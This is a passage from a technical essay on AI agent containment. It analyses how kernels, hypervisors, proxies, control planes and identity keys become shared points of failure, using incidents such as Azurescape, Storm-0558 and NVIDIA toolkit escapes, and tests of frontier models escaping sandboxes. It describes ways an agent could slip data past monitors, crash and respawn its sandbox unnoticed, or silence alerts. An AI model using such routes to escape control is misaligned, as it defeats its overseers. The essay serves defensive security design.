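where Q₁ is the chance that a given component fails separately, Q₂ the chance of a shared failure of a given pair, and Q₃ the chance of a shared failure of all three. Two separate failures have to coincide for the squared term to matter, so the sets with a single element usually dominate unless shared failures are extremely rare.

The same method works for the bug-fixing agent. Let the unwanted outcome be that the agent's code sends data to an unapproved address without any alarm reaching staff. Suppose that only the host sensor raises alarms, and that the rules steering traffic to the proxy sit on the agent's worker. The minimal cut sets are then:

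- full control of the worker's kernel
- full control of the control plane
- a flaw in the proxy, together with a miss by the host sensor

The output classifier is not in the list because it only checks replies on their way to a developer, so even a perfect classifier would not change the chance of this outcome.

Now suppose the company adds a firewall outside the worker, beyond the control plane's authority, that accepts outgoing traffic only from the proxy. An attacker who controls the kernel now also needs a flaw in the proxy or the firewall, but one who controls the control plane still needs nothing else, because they can rewrite the proxy's rules and remove the sensor. The company can learn all of this without estimating any probabilities.

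### An attacker who looks for the shared flaw

It is doubtful that models built on equipment failures apply to AI containment at all. A pump does not break down more often when its backup is weak, but an attacker can look for the weakest point, try again after a failure and reuse whatever works.

Repeated tries greatly increase the chance of at least one success. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The four safeguards on one platform with a beta of 0.1 give roughly these odds. If the safeguards failed independently, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be only about 1%.

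Real tries are not independent, so the 63% figure, which assumes independence, may be too high or too low. Suppose that "1%" means a 1% chance that the installed kernel has a flaw the attacker can exploit. Every try targets the same kernel, so the chance of success after 100 tries is still only 1%. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance could instead rise well above 63%. Failed tries may also alert staff, who can end the attack before the hundredth.

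Anthropic measured a prompt injection success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% over 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 10% of the time. Some test cases may have resisted every variation the attackers tried, but rounding in the 0.1% figure could account for much of the gap.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection in response to an article about Dung and Mai's paper in the online magazine Foom. The commenter argued that it does not matter whether failures are normally correlated, because an intelligent adversary can make them happen at the same time. The article's author accepted the criticism.

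The worked example supports the objection, because its 1-in-100 figure is an average over all attacks, whose odds differ widely. An attacker with a working exploit for the platform will succeed nearly every time, while one without it needs four separate failures to coincide, which happens about 1 time in 15,000. A measured beta would show how common the shared failure was among past attacks, which is a poor guide once somebody has found the flaw and can use it at will.

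Yang acknowledges the same limit in the results for action reviewers. No attacker adapted to the reviewers during the test, and Yang warns that someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule set missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from an area it was not written to cover. The near-independence of the rules and the judge therefore does not protect against someone who tries to beat both.

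Dependence still matters despite this objection. An attacker can make failures coincide only if there is some way to make each safeguard fail. The upper bound also holds, provided that the developer measures failure rates against people who are trying hard to defeat the system. If one safeguard stops 99% of the attacks that skilled opponents devise against the whole system, the safeguards can all fail together on at most 1% of those attacks.

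Dependence also affects how much work an attacker has to do. When layers have unrelated flaws, the attacker needs more exploits, and each extra one is another chance to make a mistake or set off an alarm. Minimal cut sets identify the combinations of failures that are just enough to defeat the whole system, and they remain useful when nobody can credibly estimate the probability of any of those failures.

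The number of elements in a set is only a rough guide to how hard the attack is. Suppose an attacker would need 60 days to take over the kernel, 10 days to find a flaw in the proxy and 5 days to evade the host sensor. The two-element set then takes the least work, at 15 days, so a sensible attacker would ignore the kernel. The company would do better to strengthen the proxy first, even though the kernel looks more alarming on a diagram. Anthropic's experience, in which the home-made proxy failed while the hypervisor and the system-call filter proved dependable, suggests that this ordering is realistic.

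Estimates of effort can go out of date suddenly, for example when someone publishes a working exploit. A list of cut sets can also miss a dependency, just as a system diagram can. Cut sets are therefore better for comparing two designs than for certifying that either one is safe.

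## Safeguards that share a kernel or hypervisor

An attacker with full control of the worker's kernel can get data out of the bug-fixing agent's container unseen, without compromising anything else. How much this should worry the company depends on how far anyone can trust a kernel to enforce security. Computer scientists have had a standard for judging this trust since 1972.

### The reference monitor

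The standard comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson worried more about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs than about outsiders. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, since its developer deliberately lets it run code.

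Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must run on every attempt, without exception ("always invoked").
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a designer exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and verifiable. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case.

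Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted that restriction for most of the operating system, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system did not itself qualify as a reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely and test teams had repeatedly broken into it. In the study's second volume, Anderson explains that size is dangerous in this kind of design because, when the whole operating system has unrestricted access to memory, every part of it has to be correct.

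Linux has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its kernel runs with full privileges and has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine loads only a fraction of them. The kernel does fairly well on the first requirement, since a process in a container can't open a file without a system call. It clearly fails the third, so nobody can be sure whether it meets the second.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For a container boundary, it includes the processor, the kernel and any program on the host that can change the container's limits. A text editor inside the container is outside the trusted computing base, because a bug in it can't give an attacker more access than the container already had. Anderson assumed that the hardware worked properly, but it doesn't always.

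### One kernel under four safeguards

Besides the container boundary and the system-call filter, the worker's kernel runs the host firewall, a set of rules that its networking code applies to traffic. In the example deployment, these rules steer the container's traffic to the proxy. The host sensor gets its data on new processes and opened files from the kernel, whether the sensor runs inside the kernel or as an ordinary program.

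An attacker who controls the kernel therefore controls all four. This is a practical concern for AI developers, because the July 2026 incident at OpenAI included a kernel-level compromise. The table covers the example deployment again and adds the company's optional firewall, which sits outside the worker.

| Safeguard | After an attacker takes over the worker's kernel |
|---|---|
| Launch check | Its verdict was sound, but the limits it approved no longer bind the container |
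| Container boundary | Lost |
| System-call filter | Lost |
| Firewall rules on the worker | Lost |
| Outbound proxy | Still filters whatever reaches it, but traffic can go around it |
| Output classifier | Still checks replies on their way to developers |
| Host sensor | Earlier alerts remain reliable, but silence no longer means that all is well |
| Log collector | Records already in the central store remain reliable, but later ones do not |
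| Firewall outside the worker | Still blocks traffic that has not come from the proxy |

Staff need to know roughly when the takeover happened to use the surviving records properly. The attacker controls the worker's clock, so its timestamps can't be trusted, but the central store can log when each record arrived. Investigators should distrust everything the worker sent after the first suspicious record.

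A component's compromise domain is everything an attacker can control after taking it over. For the worker's kernel, that includes every other container on the machine and the passwords and keys inside them. The proxy and the classifier are outside this domain only because they run on other workers. Unless the company has set a rule that keeps them off the agent's worker, a routine restart could move the proxy there, and one kernel exploit would then defeat the proxy as well.

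A compromised kernel also makes repair difficult, because the attacker can falsify the results of any security scan that relies on it. The company should disconnect the machine using controls outside the machine, then rebuild it from a clean copy.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a different kernel from the host's, but each of the several ways to do this still leaves the agent and host sharing something.

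| Isolation | What handles the agent's system calls | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host kernel | The host kernel, the software that starts containers, the processor |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor, which makes a limited set of calls to the host kernel | A smaller part of the host kernel, the software that starts containers, the processor |
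| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel | The hypervisor, many simulated devices, the processor |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | The hypervisor, a few simulated devices, the processor |

gVisor, which Google developed, is a user-space kernel. It is an ordinary program that does much of a kernel's work for the container. When the agent's code asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request, and turns to the host kernel only for what it can't do alone. A bug in a rarely used part of the host kernel is then much harder for the agent to reach.

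A virtual machine goes further, because the agent's code never makes system calls to the host kernel. But the guest still needs devices such as a network card and a disk, which software on the host simulates. A full virtual machine may have dozens of these devices, while a microVM has only a few, which leaves less code to attack and comes closer to Anderson's third requirement. Amazon Web Services uses microVMs for two services that run customers' code. On many Linux hosts the hypervisor is part of the host kernel, so even a microVM may depend on that kernel, though the guest can reach far less of it.

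Prasakis describes another approach, in which the boundary lies inside a language runtime, the software that executes programs in a particular language. The runtime blocks operations the program should not perform. Of the 22 agent sandboxes Prasakis classified, 12 give the agent a separate kernel, 7 share the host's, and 3 rely on a runtime or offer a mixture. Coding agents from several leading AI companies, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have built-in sandboxes that do not use a separate kernel.

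Moving the bug-fixing agent's container into a microVM would change the company's cut sets. If the steering rules and the host sensor stay on the host, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls neither. Getting data out without raising an alarm would then take at least one more flaw, perhaps in the hypervisor. However, as with Claude Cowork, the sensor couldn't see inside the virtual machine, so an attacker might need to do less to avoid detection.

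Anderson's panel considered virtual machines in 1972 and noted that they might restrict sharing too much for some uses. Developers still face that trade-off, because an agent usually needs a network connection and a way to exchange files with its user, and each connects it to software on the host. For many AI workloads, the most troublesome connection is the one to the graphics processor.

### Two flaws in NVIDIA's container software

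An ordinary container can't use the host's graphics processor (GPU) without help. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit attaches the GPU and its supporting files to a container while the container is starting. It does this from the host, with the host's privileges, before the container's restrictions are all in force. The toolkit is therefore part of the trusted computing base of every container it prepares, though few people would think to include it in a diagram of their safeguards.

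In September 2024 the cloud security company Wiz discovered a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Anyone who controlled a container image, the package of files from which a container starts, could use the flaw to take over the host. The toolkit could be made to give the container access to the host's files, and the kernel allowed that access. Wiz confirmed that the flaw also affected gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. That kernel does little good if a privileged program on the host opens a way around it.

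Wiz's researchers tried the flaw on the cloud services Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate (which runs AI models for its customers). *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson, 2025) reports that the flaw had a minor impact on one service and led to a complete takeover of another. On the third, the researchers reached other systems from there but set off the defenders' alarms.

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) reports that the researchers found credentials on two of the hosts. At Replicate, they found a password for a central task queue, which could have exposed other customers' prompts and results and let an attacker interfere with them. At DigitalOcean, they found powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which could have given an attacker access to customers' secrets, source code and models.

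By elimination, the minor impact was probably at Azure. One of Azure's container services gives each customer a dedicated virtual machine, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. If Wiz tested a service with that layout, an escape from the container would have reached only a machine with no other customers on it. The layout does not guarantee isolation, though, because Unit 42 also reported an attack on that service that crossed from one customer to another through the cluster's shared management system.

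The toolkit had the same flaw in all three places, so the difference in damage must have come from the surrounding environments. A developer who can't rule out a container escape can still control which passwords an escaped agent would find.

Wiz initially told users to install version 1.16.2, but NVIDIA's security team then found that the patch did not fully solve the problem. Version 1.17.4 fixed it fully. Systems that attached GPUs through a newer standard, the Container Device Interface, had never used the faulty code.

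In May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, Wiz reported to NVIDIA another flaw that let a malicious container gain full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* (2025) rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 15 July, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit removed the flaw. Anyone who could not upgrade at once could switch off the optional start-up step that contained it. On 17 July, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) rated the flaw critical for Amazon Linux.

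This time Wiz demonstrated the takeover only on a test machine. It warned that attackers could steal other customers' data from shared AI services, which is an inference, but a reasonable one after the results at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

The two flaws probably share a root cause. In both, a program with full privileges on the host relied on material the customer had supplied in the container image. Rashidi points to a similar escape, which also came to light in 2024, in runc, the program that starts containers on many systems. Fixing each bug separately leaves this reliance in place, so more escapes of the same kind would not be surprising. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around any container that runs untrusted code.

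### Leaks through the processor

Two virtual machines on one host have separate kernels but may share a processor. Processors store recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. They also carry out some instructions early, before determining whether the program needs them or is allowed to run them. Both practices leave traces, so a program in one virtual machine can sometimes time its own memory accesses to work out what data another machine has been using. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes such attacks as particularly worrying in public clouds, where unrelated customers share hardware.

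*Rain* (2026), a paper by the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, describes an attack that let one virtual machine on Google's cloud read another's memory. The attack combined L1TF, a flaw in some Intel processors that researchers had discovered in January 2018, with a weakness in the Linux hypervisor. Cloud providers had protections against L1TF, and the hypervisor weakness was harmless by itself. VUSec listed the other virtual machines on the host, then the programs running inside one of them, and finally read the private key that a web server used to prove its identity. Getting the key took 15 hours on average.

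On AWS, which had additional layers of defence, VUSec could learn only which other virtual machines were on the host, information that SecurityWeek describes as non-sensitive. The comparison is good evidence for layering, since the extra defences worked even though the processor leaked.

No customers were in danger, because *Rain* used dedicated hosts on which every virtual machine belonged to the researchers. Google paid a reward of $151,515 for the result, the highest its cloud programme offers. Linux developers have since patched the second weakness, but L1TF remains in the older processors. VUSec argues that providers can't rely on mitigating such flaws one at a time while leaving the root cause in place.

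AMD's processors have had a comparable problem. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes a method for testing whether processors leak data between programs, kernels and virtual machines. The method detected all six known leaks that were possible in the tested configurations and found four new ones. One of the new leaks allowed a virtual machine to infer the contents of another's memory if the data was in the cache. The paper demonstrates this with a short test program, which is much easier than stealing a key from a commercial cloud. AMD issued processor updates in July 2025, alongside changes to operating systems. The tests also reproduced six known flaws in earlier patches, which is a reason to be cautious about any single fix.

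Unlike a kernel takeover, a processor leak lets an attacker read memory but not change it, so every safeguard keeps working. But if a monitor on the same host keeps a password in memory, the attacker could steal it and then switch the monitor off through the normal controls. An AI developer can avoid this by keeping monitors and their passwords off any physical machine that runs an agent, which is usually easier than keeping up with every processor flaw.

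### The CrowdStrike outage

A safeguard inside the kernel can also cause a failure without any attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and on Windows part of it runs in the kernel. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent these sensors a faulty update to their detection rules. The new rules required 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the sensor read past the end of the input list. Because this happened in the kernel, it crashed the whole computer, whereas the same mistake in an ordinary program would probably have crashed only that program.

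Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company later made the sensor check how many inputs it had, and began to release such updates in stages.

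A sensor depends on the kernel, but the outage shows that once part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, everything on the machine also depends on the sensor working. The crash took the hosts offline but did not itself give attackers access. This is a fairly safe way for an agent's containment to fail, since the agent's code stops too.

Installing such a sensor on the machines that run a company's monitors but not on those that run its agents would be much less safe, because a bad update would stop the monitors while the agents kept running. To prevent this, the company could set the agents' tools to stop working whenever the monitors stop responding. It could also run most of the sensor as an ordinary program, which makes crashes less damaging but may make it easier for an intruder with administrator rights to switch the sensor off.

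### How well isolation holds against AI models

Specialists at Wiz and VUSec broke these barriers, and in 2026 researchers tested whether AI models could do similar work. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) found that models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. The most capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at least once on each of the 18 tasks. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber could break out of a virtual machine on a developer's computer.

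Isolation can still be useful despite both results. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves, told the models to escape and had no active monitoring. Careful configuration and timely updates would have removed most of the weaknesses. They also relied on a virtual machine to hold any model that escaped its container. They cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

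Dinaburg's computer was an easier target than a well-run cloud server because it ran an older release of Linux with the protections against processor flaws turned off. Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host before the model had gained control. One of the host's access rules blocked another line of attack. The virtual machine software was a general-purpose package, so the results apply less to the microVMs that cloud providers use.

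Better maintenance would not have been enough, though. Dinaburg updated the host after the first attempt, and after the second rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code with only the features it needed. The model still got out, partly by finding flaws that nobody had reported.

Crashes were common in the container tests too. In the longer runs, the sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues point out that a crash in a real deployment would end the agent's activity and attract attention, but this is true only if somebody investigates. Kubernetes replaces failed containers automatically, so an agent could crash its sandbox at night and get a new one before anybody noticed. Developers should treat an unexplained kernel crash while an agent is running as a possible attack, and keep the agent stopped until someone has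 investigated.

The case for trusting well-configured isolation rests mostly on experience. Anthropic has found its hypervisor and system-call filter dependable, and AWS's extra defences limited what VUSec could read. But Anderson warned that when a skilled team fails to break into a system, the owner learns only that this team did not find a way in.

The warning matters more when the attackers are improving quickly. In the first container tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, solved none of the tasks in the two hardest categories. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved each one at least once in five tries, though it could use up to 40 times as much text per attempt. Many of the original runs cost about a dollar each, so repeated attempts are also cheap.

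A developer should still use a virtual machine, keep it up to date and give the agent as few connections to the host as possible. These measures remove the easy escapes and force an attacker to find rarer flaws, which takes time and often causes crashes that staff can notice. But if the agent has strong hacking skills, the developer should plan for it to take control of the entire host. The firewall that blocks data theft, the stored records and the switch that ends the run should be on other machines, or under a supervisor with its own hardware. Separating them helps little if the agent's host holds a password that gives access to them.

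## Safeguards that share a network path, control plane or identity system

Safeguards that run outside the agent's host no longer depend on its kernel, but they still need a network path to communicate with other machines, a control plane to manage them and an identity system to determine whose instructions to accept. If several safeguards share any one of these, an attacker may be able to defeat them all through it without attacking a kernel.

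The best public evidence comes from cloud computing. Of the five failures below, researchers showed that two were possible, attackers caused one, and two were accidents.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Shared component | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azurescape, 2021 | Proved possible by researchers | A cluster's management system | Separation between customers | The researchers told Microsoft |
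| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Proved possible by a researcher | Microsoft's identity service | Access rules, separation between organisations, most customer logs | The researcher told Microsoft |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Used by attackers | A signing key | Login checks, separation between consumer and business email | A customer's own alert |
| Facebook outage, 2021 | Accident | The company's backbone network | Repair tools and remote access | Services went offline |
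| Google Cloud outage, 2025 | Accident | A policy-checking service | Some customers' monitoring, Google's status page | Google's engineers responded within two minutes |

### Proxies, package mirrors and name lookup

The outbound proxy in the example deployment exists to restrict the bug-fixing agent, but once it works, engineers are likely to send other traffic through it. This could include the output classifier's requests to a model hosted by an outside supplier and the host sensor's alerts to an outside paging service. Both safeguards would then share the proxy with the agent.

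If this proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection, which is harmless, but the classifier can't get verdicts and the sensor can't page anyone. An attacker who takes over the proxy can do more damage by letting the agent's traffic out and discarding the alerts, which are the only way staff would find out.

A package mirror is an internal copy of public software packages. It lets an agent install software without internet access, but the mirror itself usually needs that access to fetch packages it doesn't have yet. A shared package service played a part in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. If the machines that run the proxy and the classifier install updates from the same mirror, someone who controls it could tamper with the safeguards' software as well as the agent's. Digitally signing the packages reduces this danger, provided that the signing key is not on the mirror.

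Name lookup is easy to forget because it happens automatically. Before a program can connect to a named service, it has to get the service's numerical address from a name server. If the proxy, the classifier and the alerting system all use one name server, an outage there may stop all three, even if they are working properly. An attacker in control of the name server could also send alerts to an address where nobody receives them. Encryption normally prevents an impostor from posing as the paging service, but the alert still wouldn't be delivered.

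Approved destinations are also part of the shared path. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found a way to send data out through an approved server from Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for isolating AI agents' code, while everything looked normal from inside the sandbox.

A company can look for these dependencies by tracing one alert from the sensor to the phone of the person on duty and listing every machine and lookup it needs. Anything on that list that the agent's traffic also uses deserves attention. A regular all-is-well signal from the monitor also helps, if a system elsewhere pages staff when the signal stops. However, an attacker who controls the path could pass on the regular signal and drop the alerts, unless encryption makes the two look alike.

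### Why a control plane is more powerful than one host

Someone who takes over a worker's kernel controls the safeguards on that machine, while the control plane can restart, reconfigure or remove safeguards on every worker in the cluster. In the example deployment, an administrator could change the proxy's list of approved destinations, delete the host sensor from every worker and start a new container without the usual limits. An attacker with the same powers would not need a flaw in the proxy, the sensor or the kernel, because all three follow the control plane's instructions by design.

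These changes are also hard to notice, because engineers restart and reconfigure software every day and a log entry for a replaced proxy looks much like any other. The control plane automatically replaces missing containers. This normally protects the company by bringing back a crashed sensor, but it also restores a malicious container if an attacker has added one to the control plane's list. An engineer who kills that container on one worker may find it running again a minute later.

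How much of this an attacker can do depends on which account or program they have taken over, and Microsoft's experience in 2021 suggests that a company can easily give one too much authority.

### Azurescape

Azure Container Instances lets customers run containers without managing servers, and gives each customer a dedicated virtual machine. Almost anyone can sign up, so Microsoft designed the service to withstand malicious customers. But many of the virtual machines belonged to the same Kubernetes cluster and shared a control plane.

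Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* reports that the service started containers with a version of runc from October 2016. That version had publicly known flaws, and the researchers escaped their container. The virtual machine still kept them in, as Microsoft had intended, and a firewall apparently blocked connections to neighbouring machines.

A component of the management software sent customers' machines a credential that was valid across the whole cluster. Anyone who obtained it could take control of every customer's containers there. The virtual machines and the firewall could not prevent this, because the management system had legitimate access to all the machines. The credential was unnecessary, and Unit 42 suspected that it was left over from an older design.

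The cluster that Unit 42 examined had about 100 customer containers on about 120 machines, and each region seemed to have a few dozen such clusters. Splitting customers among clusters therefore limited what an attacker could reach at once, but an attacker who kept creating containers could have landed on several clusters, as Unit 42's own containers did. In Unit 42's tests at the time, about 37% of new containers went to Kubernetes clusters. The rest ran on another Microsoft system, which the flaw did not affect.

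Microsoft stopped the component from sending out the credential. Unit 42 then found an unrelated flaw in the same component that led to the same result, and Microsoft fixed that too. The deeper problem was probably the component's power over the entire cluster, without which neither flaw would have been nearly as serious.

Microsoft learned of the problem from the researchers. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* reports no known use by attackers, and Microsoft's *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerability in Azure Container Instances Service* (2021) reports no indication that anyone accessed customer data. As a precaution, Microsoft told customers the research might have affected to revoke any privileged credentials they had put on the service before 31 August 2021.

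An AI developer who gives each agent its own virtual machine has roughly the arrangement Microsoft had. The developer also needs to check what the management system sends to those machines, and what an agent with full control of its machine could do with it.

### Why a signing key can be more powerful still

A control plane accepts commands from anyone with valid administrator credentials. The identity system determines which credentials are valid, often for many clusters as well as email, code repositories and the log store.

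When a user logs in, the identity system checks a password and perhaps a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a token, which other services accept in place of a fresh login. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and each service checks the signature before accepting the token. Someone who steals the key can make valid tokens for any user it covers, without going through the identity system.

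An attacker with a forged administrator token may be able to disable safeguards that are all working as designed. The control plane finds the token's signature valid and deletes the sensor, and the log store accepts the same token and deletes the records. Any surviving records will attribute the attacker's actions to the impersonated administrator.

The danger depends on the key's scope. A key that signs tokens for every customer of a cloud provider gives its holder far more power than control of a single cluster would, because the holder can access the administrator accounts of all those customers' clusters.

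### The Entra ID flaw

Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, gives each organisation its own tenant, a separate collection of users, groups and access rules. In July 2025 a security researcher discovered a flaw that could have let an attacker act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any tenant (dirkjanm, *One Token to rule them all*).

The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's services used to act on a user's behalf when calling each other. An old interface for managing tenants did not properly check which tenant an actor token came from, so it accepted a token from the researcher's test tenant as valid for other tenants.

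Most of an organisation's usual protections would not have helped. Conditional Access, which organisations use to restrict logins, for instance to company devices, did not apply to actor tokens, and no other setting would have blocked them. Nobody could cancel a token during the 24 hours it was valid. The organisation's logs would not have shown that the token existed, or that someone had used it to read user details and security policies.

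Changes usually left an audit record. The record showed the impersonated administrator's name, so it would have looked legitimate to most people, but it also showed the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange. With help from other researchers, dirkjanm used this mismatch to write a search that organisations could run on their logs. The search could not detect an attacker who had only read data.

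Some governments use separate national versions of Microsoft's cloud, which have their own signing keys. The researcher could not test these versions without access to them, but thought an attack from the public cloud was unlikely to work there. If so, the separate keys protected the national clouds from a flaw that no customer's settings could have stopped.

Microsoft received the report on 14 July and released a worldwide fix on 17 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, rates it 10 out of 10 for severity and lists a proof of concept but no attacks. Microsoft found no abuse in its own monitoring data either, but customers had few records of their own to check this against. The researcher tested the flaw only on tenants he was allowed to use, so its worldwide reach is an inference, though a well-founded one.

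### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, attackers used a stolen signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The attackers read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

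Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, so it should not have given access to business or government email. Customers had asked for a single list of the valid keys for both systems. Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that checks tokens, and the list became a coupling factor between two systems that Microsoft meant to keep separate. Some applications then accepted a consumer key for a business account. With the key and this flaw, an attacker could open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

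The key should also have been out of use by then, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic alerts to notify the responsible teams of the age of active keys.

A forged token takes the place of a completed login, so a strong password or second proof of identity would not have protected the victims. State Department security staff still noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

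The alerts worked because they relied on logs of mailbox access, which still recorded the attackers' activity when they used forged tokens. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduced the attackers' method of downloading mail and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving these records. However, Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Even after Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the Commerce Department, staff there could not see earlier activity.

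State could still detect the attack but could not end it, because only Microsoft could cancel the key. The attackers were still reading State's mailboxes on 20 June. By Microsoft's initial account, they took data from the Commerce Department on 21 June, five days after State's warning. Microsoft told Commerce on 23 June and invalidated the key on 24 June, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's timeline. In terms of the three-premise argument, something outside the shared component revealed the attack, but too late to prevent the theft of Commerce's data.

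Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, the attackers began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that the fix worked. Invalidating the key also made any new token signed with it a certain sign of an attacker.

The attackers compromised 22 organisations, a small number given that their key could open almost any mailbox. Microsoft believes they limited themselves, weighing what they wanted against the risk of detection. They could also have used the key on other Microsoft applications. The number of victims therefore does not measure how well any safeguard worked.

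Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it announced that the attackers had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key, so nobody could be sure that the original weakness was gone or that the attackers had taken no other keys.

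The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, partly because other cloud providers had stronger controls. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can recognise one that it never issued. This check is useful, but the database is another shared component, and if it fails, the provider has to decide whether to accept tokens it can't look up. AWS and Oracle use separate keys for different customers, which addresses the common-cause problem more directly because one stolen key can't open everyone's accounts.

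### Failing open and failing closed at Facebook

A safeguard that stops working fails open if the activity it checks continues unchecked, and fails closed if that activity stops too. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 included both kinds of failure.

Facebook engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, when a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity instead cut all its connections (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

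Facebook's name servers, which tell the rest of the internet how to find its services, were at smaller sites. Engineers had designed them to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the local connection was faulty. That rule is sensible when one site has a problem, but with the whole backbone down, every site lost contact and all the name servers withdrew, although they still worked. Their withdrawal was a common-mode failure within a larger cascade.

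Without name lookup, many of the engineers' internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. Their normal remote access was down, and so was the separate network they kept for emergencies. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees lost company email and internal messaging and were locked out of their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. The badge system had failed closed, which keeps out intruders but also people who may be needed for the repair.

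Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. The company later defended this security, arguing that better protection every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That seems right for a social network, where the delay mainly prolonged the loss of service. If an AI developer were trying to stop an agent that was attacking another company, the same delay could do much more harm. The staff who can end a run need a way to do it that works without the company network, its name servers or its badges.

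Facebook's regular drills, in which it shut down whole data centres or regions, helped it restart services without further crashes. But it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud checks every request to its services, for example to see whether the customer has permission and is within quota. A program called Service Control does much of this checking. Each region has its own copy with its own database, which ought to keep a fault in one region from affecting the others.

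Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces Google's report on how this separation failed. On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The new code could crash if a policy contained blank fields, but the release didn't reveal this because no policy used the code yet. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region.

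This was a common-mode failure of the kind Shorthill and colleagues describe. Releasing the code gradually gave little protection because the data that triggered the defect went everywhere at once.

Service Control failed closed, so Google's services refused requests that it could not check. These included Google's tools for identity management, logging, monitoring and security. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and understood the cause within ten. They finished switching off the faulty code in about 40 minutes, though one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's status page was also down, so customers saw the first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

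The most worrying detail for an AI developer is that computing resources customers were already using kept running. An agent on a virtual machine at Google could have continued working while the developer's monitoring failed, and Google's management system might have rejected staff requests to shut the machine down. Rejecting requests is normally the safe choice, but in this case it would have left the agent running. Nobody has reported such a case, but it is realistic given which services failed.

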